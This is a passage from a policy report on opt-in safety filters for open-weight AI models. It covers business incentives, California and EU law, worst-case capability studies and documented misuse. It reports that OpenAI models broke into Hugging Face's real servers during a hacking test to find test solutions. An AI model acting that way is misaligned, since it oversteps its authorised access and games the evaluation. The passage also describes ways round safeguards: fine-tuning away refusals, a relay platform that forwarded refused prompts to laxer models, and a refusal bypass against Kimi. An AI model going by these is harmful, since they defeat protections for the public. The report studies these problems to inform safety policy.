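Some businesses that run a model for the public don't want anyone to come to harm but do little to prevent it. A careless company builds an app on a downloaded model and never thinks about filters, perhaps because the hosted model it used before already had them. A reluctant company knows about filters but has decided they cost too much.

A reminder or a better default may be enough for a careless company, but a reluctant one needs a reason to include the safeguard that outweighs its reason to leave it out. François and colleagues say that where regulation is missing or still changing, the risk to a company's reputation is often its main motive for adopting safety measures. That motive is strong for a company that sells to schools but weak for an anonymous website. For a service whose customers chose it because it refuses very little, concern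 for reputation can even be a reason to leave safeguards out.

### What a safeguard costs a business

The first reason is the computing power a filter needs. The 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard needs about as much memory as Qwen 3.8 27B, so a company that runs Qwen behind this filter needs almost twice as much memory as it would for Qwen alone. A much smaller filter, such as the 1B version of Llama Guard 3, needs less memory, but it may do little better than chance at deciding which messages to flag.

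Filters also make users wait. Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, but a filter that checks the whole answer can't start until the model has finished. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits six seconds for a 300-token answer, plus the time the check takes, before seeing any of it. The company can check the answer in pieces instead, but then users may read the start of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

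Staff time adds to the cost of safety tools. François and colleagues report that the lack of common standards makes the tools slower and more expensive to install, and that new risks appear so quickly that companies struggle to keep the tools up to date.

The filter also wrongly blocks some requests. This is a nuisance in a homework app, but in a companion app it interrupts what the user may experience as a conversation with a friend, and some users will cancel their subscriptions.

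For most companies, a more accurate filter reduces this last drawback because it makes fewer mistakes. But for a role-play service that sells sexual or violent stories, a more accurate filter would block more of what customers pay for, so the company becomes more reluctant to use one as filters improve.

### A companion app and an image generator

The technology news site Built In names Replika as a companion service in its account of California's new chatbot law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Luka removed erotic role-play from the app at about the same time. Many users protested, and the following month the company restored it for people who had signed up before February. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million after finding, among other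 things, that Replika had no way to check users' ages, although Luka claimed to exclude minors.

The authority's findings are about the service and don't establish whether the model behind it had open weights. But Luka clearly controlled the service, since it removed a feature and restored part of it within weeks.

The best-known recent case of fake intimate images involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit images of people who had not consented, including minors. The article doesn't explain how that figure was reached, so it is only a rough indication of scale. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises reporting by Politico, reports that Grok allowed such images only briefly and that one showed Sweden's deputy prime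 minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

Grok's image generator was xAI's own hosted system, not an open-weight release. Open weights add to the problem because they let a small company start a similar service without asking the owner of a closed model for access.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) binds "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes some video-game characters, simple voice assistants, and bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

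An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI;
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
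- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243 doesn't mention filters, but an operator can't refer a suicidal user to a helpline without detecting the message, so in practice it needs a filter or a model that reliably does the same job. The law doesn't set a minimum detection rate. It also doesn't require the operator to end a conversation or alert anyone, so a system that flagged hundreds of messages, as ChatGPT did in Adam Raine's case, could meet the referral requirement by showing a helpline number each time.

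The duties to minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, so a company can avoid them by not checking ages. This rewards the failing that the Italian authority found at Replika.

The law relies on lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can ask a court to order the operator to comply, and can claim legal fees plus the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a court counted each missed reminder as a separate violation, a teenager who should have received 60 reminders could claim $60,000. The teenager would first have to discover that the reminders were missing and show that this caused an injury.

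SB 243 does not distinguish open models from closed ones, so a company that builds a companion chatbot on downloaded weights is an operator under the law. A developer that only publishes the weights probably is not, because nobody can chat with the model until someone runs it.

### The EU ban on fake intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added these bans. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) notes that they do not exempt systems already on the market.

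The AI Act uses "provider" for a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. This report calls a company that builds an image app on a downloaded model a deployer, but under the Act it will usually be the app's provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the legal text, sets out two ways a provider can break the law.

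One way to break the law is to offer a system intended for making the prohibited material. An app for undressing people in photographs without their consent is therefore illegal, whatever filters it has.

The other concerns systems with a lawful purpose, such as a general image generator. The provider breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the prohibited material without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. The regulation's examples of suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The provider can choose among them, but its choice must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. A reluctant provider may therefore leave out a particular filter only if its other safeguards meet that standard.

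The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from these bans. Under the regulation, how a provider should respond to later misuse depends partly on how it distributes its system, including through open-source release. The safeguards must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that don't involve significant technical modification. Leaving out the filter that came with Stable Diffusion took very little work, so a developer that releases a complete image system may not meet this requirement with an optional filter alone. Undoing the model's training might count as significant modification, but the regulation doesn't define the term. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*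 (2026).

The ban on images of adults covers only realistic depictions of intimate body parts or sexually explicit activity. The image of Ebba Busch in a bikini would probably fall outside it, even though the Grok scandal prompted the ban.

A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act applies the higher of these limits to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones.

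A reluctant company's response to such a fine depends on the chance of having to pay it. Suppose safeguards would cost a role-play service €300,000 a year, mostly in lost subscriptions, and the fine for leaving them out would be €2 million. If the company puts the chance of a fine at 5% a year, it expects to lose €100,000 a year by ignoring the law, which is less than the safeguards would cost. At 20%, it expects to lose €400,000, so complying is cheaper.

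The early signs of enforcement are mixed. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The first day of a ban is a poor guide to its eventual effect, but a website owner who saw this would have little reason to comply quickly.

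Regulators can also pressure the companies that such services need to reach customers. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were preventing undressing apps from spreading through their app stores, search results and social networks. This pressure matters most for services outside the EU, whose owners may ignore a European fine but still need an app store listing. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects that the ban will make such images harder to create and will force at least the large companies to think more about protection.

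### Compensation for people who come to harm

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a person claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. It doesn't require companies to install anything. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

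A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court has to consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including how children will predictably behave. A company can't make an unsafe product acceptable by listing its dangers in a warning. A rival's better product is not enough to prove a defect, but a company that offered teenagers a companion app with no filter would struggle to defend that choice when it could have downloaded a filter for free.

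The claimant must have suffered damage that the directive recognises, such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private data. An invasion of privacy doesn't qualify on its own. A woman who finds her face in a fake intimate image would need to show that the image had damaged her health. She would also have to prove that the defect caused the damage. However, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume the link if an AI system's complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

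The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the homework company builds such a model into its app, the company is liable for the model's defects and the volunteers who made it are not. The same applies if the company relies on a free filter from a non-commercial project. A company that sells a filter can be liable, because a court can find a safety product defective if it fails at its only purpose, as with a smoke alarm that doesn't sound.

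The directive is less clear about companies such as Meta that give weights away as part of a larger business, since supplying something free can still be a commercial activity. The directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use and modify. Many open-weight models may not fit that description because they come without their training code or with limits on use. A deployer can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could count as a substantial modification because it increases the risk.

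| | SB 243 | EU ban | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Operators of companion chatbots available in California | Providers of AI systems in the EU, and professional users who make the material deliberately | Manufacturers of products, including software, and in some cases importers and sellers |
| What it demands | A suicide and self-harm protocol, notices, and extra protection for known minors | No system intended for the material, and reasonable safeguards on systems that could foreseeably produce it | The safety that the public is entitled to expect |
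| Cost of ignoring it | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Full compensation, with no upper limit |
| Freely released models | Not mentioned | Covered, with some allowance for the method of release | Excluded if supplied outside a commercial activity |

### Why these duties don't reach a private copy

Each of these laws applies to what a business does for or with other people. A business has customers, income and usually a name, so an injured user can sue it and a regulator can test its app. Someone who runs an image model at home offers no service and sells no product. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so even the ban on deliberate use doesn't cover every private user.

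Extending the duty to private users would achieve little. Inspectors would have to search people's computers to check whether they had installed a filter, and users could remove it afterwards. Gomes (2026) similarly concludes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that liability gives commercial companies a reason to act but does not address non-commercial misuse.

Criminal law can reach a private user because it punishes what the person does or keeps, regardless of the software involved. A 2011 EU directive requires member countries to criminalize producing or possessing child sexual abuse material. Possession is easier to prove than production, since prosecutors must link the file to the person but don't have to show who made it or with which model. The new regulation leaves these laws in place, although a country may not punish someone twice for the same conduct.

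A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires countries to criminalise making and then publishing a sexually explicit fake, if this is likely to cause serious harm. So someone who makes such an image of an adult but never shares it may not be committing a crime in every EU country.

A law that requires safeguards can prevent harm before it happens, and it doesn't depend on what the user intended. If an innocent request to an unprotected image app produces an illegal picture, the EU ban holds the provider responsible for the missing safeguard, but not the user, because the ban exempts accidental generation. Criminal law usually applies only after someone has made the image, although the threat of prison may deter some people who have the weights.

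### Small companies and over-blocking

Businesses object that duties like these are hardest on small deployers. Before SB 243 passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill might cover "study buddy" chatbots that encourage students and keep up a conversation with them. The homework company could therefore need a lawyer just to find out whether its app is a companion. The enacted law has the same uncertainty, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because companies may disagree about when repeated conversations amount to a sustained relationship.

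EDRi, a European digital rights network, also criticises the EU ban in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). It accepts that the ban claims to address real harms but argues that lawmakers rushed it through the wrong process. It adds that companies can still export systems banned in the EU.

Lawmakers have reduced the burden. For general-purpose systems, the EU ban requires only measures that are reasonable for the system, and it limits small companies' fines. The Product Liability Directive lets a small software maker and a business customer agree that the customer won't reclaim compensation from the maker, though the injured person can still sue either of them. Free filters and ready-written policies also reduce the cost of complying. Most of the remaining cost is for legal advice and testing, which aren't much cheaper for smaller companies.

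The other objection is that companies will block too much. The European Union answers that its ban is a proportionate limit on free expression, because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people and allows consensual and medical uses. This defends the rule well, but is less convincing as a defence of how companies are likely to apply it. A filter can detect nudity but not whether the person shown consented. Services intended for making intimate images have to collect proof of consent, but a general image app will probably find it cheaper to block all nudity, including images the law allows.

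The three laws also give a cautious company reason to set its filter too strictly, because each can make it pay for failing to prevent harm but not for refusing an honest user. SB 243 limits this a little by requiring a referral when a user mentions suicide, which lets the chatbot keep talking to someone in distress. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but not how many went to people who were never at risk.

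## Why does deliberate weapons uplift fall outside its reach?

Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon can download an open-weight model and run it in private. They control the running system, want any filter off, and can use any copy of a capable enough model. An opt-in safeguard therefore fails all three tests and cannot stop them.

A student who wants other students' records has to attack the homework company's own system. A person building a weapon isn't tied to one service, because all they need from a model is its ability to explain, plan and correct mistakes. They also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, so how much a model improves their chances is a separate question from whether a filter could stop them using it.

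According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), AI developers and government safety institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The paper discusses such an attack before one has happened.

### The one person who leaves the filter out

Suppose 10,000 people and companies run the same model, and all but one install a filter that never makes a mistake. If accidents are equally likely everywhere, the filter prevents 99.99% of them. But if the one exception is trying to make a weapon, the filter does nothing to prevent it, and that weapon could do more harm than all the accidents combined.

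Accidents in consumer apps are numerous and mostly small, so it is reasonable to judge a filter by the share it prevents. But a single biological attack could kill thousands of people, so a filter that prevents most attacks still offers little reassurance.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to find out, before gpt-oss was released, how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. Other developers had estimated the risks of their open models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. They therefore assumed that the attacker would defeat the model's refusals, and measured what the model could do without them. The tests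 did not include filters, which such an attacker would not install.

The imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data, and can spend more than a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played this role using the company's own training methods. After some further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. The researchers then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was not close to a worrying level.

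OpenAI calls a model's capability "High" if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below this level. The researchers therefore compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3 to see whether it might reach High, and with other open-weight models to see whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers anything new.

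| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
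| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Even after the extra training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The model had never refused the tests, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

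Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The case for release thus depended on how little gpt-oss could add, and publishing even the best filter alongside it would not have changed that case.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The researchers did not retrain those models, so an attacker could have made them more dangerous than their scores suggest. The comparison with o3 could understate what gpt-oss can do. The researchers admit that they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a better attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

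They also share the concern that many releases, each adding little, could together reach a dangerous level. If progress continues at a similar pace, they expect even small open models may reach High. Developers would then need new ways to release models safely, because they could no longer say that the model was too weak to matter.

### METR's reservations

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the study's method. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the final version.

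OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests, and could be carried out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table shows eight, including five of the urgent ones. METR considers the other urgent recommendation only partly addressed. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High and for the reasoning behind them. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them.

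This is a serious gap, because o3 was already close to the threshold. According to METR, o3 beat the expert baseline in three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also fell short on the new test with unpublished procedures. Showing that the retrained gpt-oss is usually a little worse than o3 is reassuring only if o3 is safely below the threshold, and outsiders can't check that without knowing where the threshold is.

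METR also notes that the study did not cover attackers with more resources. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model heavily for honest reasons and publish the result. Someone intending misuse could then download a model more capable than the one OpenAI tested, even without the money or skill to make it.

Better tests would not remove all of this uncertainty. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. This limitation is a bigger problem for open weights, because a developer can't take them back if it misjudged the danger.

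### A laboratory trial with novices

Written tests don't show whether a model can help someone do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

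The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, and nobody taught them the techniques. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in for a dangerous virus. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

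Only four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they succeeded about six days earlier. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

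The trial had too few successes to rule out a real benefit. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With so many failures in both groups, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.6 times.

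Even a modest benefit could matter if many people try. Suppose 100 groups each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a weapon. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If AI made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance would rise to about 13%. The number of groups and their starting odds are invented, and the 1.4 in the trial applies to a single laboratory task, which is much easier than making a whole weapon. But an extra three percentage points would be a serious added risk if the result were an epidemic.

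The researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by providing an equipped laboratory and the materials, and by splitting the work into separate tasks. But participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The models in the trial ran without the safety filters that normally check conversations about biology, so in that respect participants were in the same position as someone running an open-weight model without a filter. Their models were also better than any open-weight model available at the time. The results therefore suggest that unfiltered open models gave most novices little practical help in the summer of 2025.

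### What newer models change

That finding is already outdated. The trial included Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic agrees that the model was far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it therefore gave its models of that period less stringent safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. It no longer considers this enough, and its newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, block a wide range of biology questions that could serve good or bad purposes.

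Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Zhang reports that Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction.

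"Could not rule out" is a much weaker claim than "found". A company may be unable to rule out a danger because its tests are poor, and Hong's trial shows that strong results on written tests may not carry over to the laboratory. But the trial did not include the newer models, so it can't show what they do. Its participants were also all novices. A trained biologist is more likely to notice when a model is wrong and to know what to ask next, so the same model might help a biologist much more.

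There is less evidence about chemical weapons. OpenAI puts biological and chemical threats in the same category, but its published study tested biology, as did Hong's trial. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard bypassed the refusals of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and got it to produce recipes for chemical weapons. This doesn't show that the recipes would work, or that they contain anything a misuser couldn't find in a library.

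All these warnings are about closed models, so their relevance to open-weight models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Zhang cites an older Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year, but Epoch AI more recently estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Even with a full year's lag, open models would have caught up with the models in Hong's trial by August 2026. They would have reached the general level of Claude Opus 4.6 in about June if the lag was four months.

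Moonshot AI says its Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. But according to CBS News, the company also claims that Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A model that trails on average can still lead at a particular task, so we can't infer from the average lag how an open model compares in biology. A developer can also deliberately make its model weaker in biology by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

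While open models lag behind, anyone who wants the most capable model has to use a hosted one and deal with its safeguards. This gives defenders some time, but perhaps not enough, because the most persistent misusers on Zhang's scale are prepared to work for more than six months and can start with the open model they already have.

### What Anthropic could see and stop

Anthropic's 2026 disclosure shows what a host can do about work that might support biological weapons. The company described five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which it banned the accounts involved. It also shared its findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate.

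The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. The company also says it can't show that anyone would ever have used the work to make a weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The cases are therefore evidence of what a host can notice, but only weak evidence of how many people seek such weapons.

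A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, including how the virus might adapt to mammals and spread through the air. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its more capable models. The researcher used weaker models instead, mostly to plan studies and analyse data, and Anthropic estimated that these models gave only limited help. Someone who holds a model's weights has no host that can restrict which model they use for a sensitive topic.

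A host can also look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected to institutions in countries it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them civilian. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes the company's view that AI providers will continue to gain "threat-relevant visibility" that even governments lack. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is hard to dispute, because no company could have reviewed the same researchers' messages if they had used private copies of an open-weight model.

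The cases also show how hosted safeguards can fail. In one, a customer of an anonymous reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filter did not block it because the application was about making a virus less harmful. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful, and the filter could not detect which purpose the customer had.

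Another case is a rare documented example of displacement. Someone asked Claude to help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but it had come through an intermediary platform that automatically sent any prompt Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards. Singh does not say whether these models had open weights. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay network, but the operator later regained access under new identities.

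Anthropic found similar cases involving conventional weapons. A China-based user building software for attacking air defences, with targets in Taiwan, also connected the software to another model, which the user ran on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the user's Claude accounts but had no control over the other model. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets had already built simulation software that would keep working without Claude.

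Determined people can sometimes get past a host's safeguards, but doing so takes time and money and risks discovery. An opt-in safeguard on a private copy doesn't present even these difficulties.

### Attackers can retry in private

A cyberattacker can also run a private copy without a filter, and any capable model is enough for much of the work. For example, finding a flaw in widely used software requires only the software and a model that can analyse it. The later stages of an attack involve contact with the victim's computers, where the victim may notice the attacker.

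Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve about three quarters of them. So many failures on a live network would probably give the attacker away, but someone searching a copy of the software for flaws at home can let the model fail hundreds of times unnoticed.

The study's reassuring cybersecurity results are now out of date. In 2025, none of the models it tested could get through the simulated networks without hints. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's real servers during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI says the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. In one case, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to find a way to run their own commands on the servers. The attack shows how much the best models had improved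 in about a year, but not what open-weight models could do at the time, because these were OpenAI's own models, one of them unreleased.

Criminals and spies already use weaker models extensively. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. It also describes criminals who stole an organisation's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A host that checks customers' identities will not stop such a thief at once, because the account belongs to the victim.

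Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This may be true, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### Defenders need the same abilities

People who respond to cyberattacks often have to do much the same things as the attacker, and do them within hours. They take malicious software apart, reconstruct the commands an intruder ran, and look for flaws before someone else exploits them. Biology has a similar overlap, since research that could make a virus more dangerous can also help produce a vaccine. But a vaccine usually takes far longer to develop than a software fix, so a scientist can more easily wait for a host to check who they are.

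Hugging Face faced this problem when it investigated the July attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent their logs to leading models through commercial APIs. The logs contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. It says its approach to the investigation let it do in hours what would normally take days. Running the model itself also kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to publicize this story, but OpenAI confirms that it was using its own open-source models to reconstruct the attack.

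At that point, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. In a passage quoted by Willison, it said the attackers might be using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Either way, they were "bound by no usage policy", while the safeguards of hosted models blocked Hugging Face's own work.

Both Hugging Face and its attacker could have left an opt-in filter off a private copy of a model, so it would have hindered neither of them. A filter that a host imposes hinders some attackers but also some defenders, which makes the choice between optional and compulsory safeguards a trade-off in cybersecurity.

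The attack on Hugging Face soon became part of a political argument. In June 2026, the Trump administration had used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after receiving reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. It had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards were robust. After the attack, David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, argued that such safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Fortune (2026) reports that he sees no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway.

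The more than 70 companies that signed the July letter defending open weights similarly wrote that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

Giving everyone the same model doesn't necessarily put attackers and defenders on an equal footing. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful method, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Defenders also can't fully trust AI tools that make mistakes, especially on the systems that most need protection. An attacker can discard a faulty result and try again, but a hospital that installs a faulty repair may have to shut down its computers. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

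A defender can prepare for the problem Hugging Face had. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test hosted models on real malicious material before an emergency, and to keep an open-weight or other local model available. A host could also verify defenders in advance and give them wider access, although a small organisation might not think to apply until someone had attacked it.

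Sacks's argument is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. If an attacker can analyse malicious software with GLM-5.2, a closed model that refuses the same job mostly inconveniences defenders. The argument is much weaker for tasks that only the best closed models can do, such as finding certain unknown software flaws. For those tasks, a host's safeguards still deny attackers a capability they can't download, and software makers can find and fix the flaws in the months before open models catch up.

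## What should cover the risks it leaves open?

Opt-in safeguards do not reduce the large risk of deliberate misuse by people who run their own copy of the model. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to estimate that risk as if these safeguards did not exist, and rely on other measures to reduce it.

### Meta's expectation for Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, July 2024) describes Meta's cybersecurity tests of its open-weight Llama 3 models. Meta also published three safety tools: Llama Guard 3 for filtering messages, Prompt Guard for detecting prompt injection, and Code Shield for catching insecure code. The researchers expected that "guardrails will be added as a best practice in all deployments" of Llama 3 and other language models.

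This is a reasonable hope for companies that want to avoid accidents. The largest Llama 3 model completed code insecurely in 31% of tests, so a software company has good reason to install Code Shield. But the model could also write moderately persuasive phishing messages, which are meant to trick a particular person into giving something away or opening a harmful file. For this risk, Wan and colleagues recommended monitoring and Llama Guard 3 on "benevolently hosted" models, which would not include a criminal's private copy.

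Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, published later that year, called the expectation "wishful thinking". The article pointed out that Meta's safety layer was an optional download and that Meta could not cut off access for people who misused its models. Its author asked Meta how it enforced its terms of use, got no reply, and found no public case of Meta enforcing them.

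The criticism is fair if Meta meant the sentence as a forecast, but it doesn't undermine the phishing test. Wan and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 without refusals and didn't count any protection from filters. Four people rated a small sample of the conversations for persuasion, on a scale from very poor to excellent. The largest Llama 3 model averaged 2.62 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. The researchers concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than models people could already use. Like OpenAI's later case for releasing gpt-oss, this conclusion doesn't depend on anyone installing a filter.

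### Counting each kind of harm separately

Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights should count opt-in safeguards when estimating accidental harm, but not when estimating deliberate misuse by people who have the weights. The safeguards should count partially against malicious users of other people's services, because a filter can block these users but some will go elsewhere.

Suppose a developer expects 100 units of harm from each of these groups. Services that install its filter account for 60% of the harm in the first two groups, and the filter catches 90% of that harm. Of the malicious users it blocks, 80% succeed with another copy of the model.

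| Source of harm | Without the filter | Share prevented | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in deployers' services | 100 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | 46 |
| Malicious users of those services | 100 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 10.8% | 89 |
| Weight-holders who intend harm | 100 | 0% | 100 |

The total falls from 300 to 235. A developer who applied the 54% reduction to all three groups would expect it to fall to 138, and would underestimate the remaining harm by about two fifths.

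Even the correct total shouldn't determine whether the developer releases the model, because fewer accidents in homework apps can't make up for a higher chance of an epidemic. The developer needs a separate limit on the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the model has to stay below it without the filter. A small reduction in the last row might be justified for impulsive misusers who leave a packaged program's filter on, but not for attacks that take months to prepare.

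### What Meta counts now

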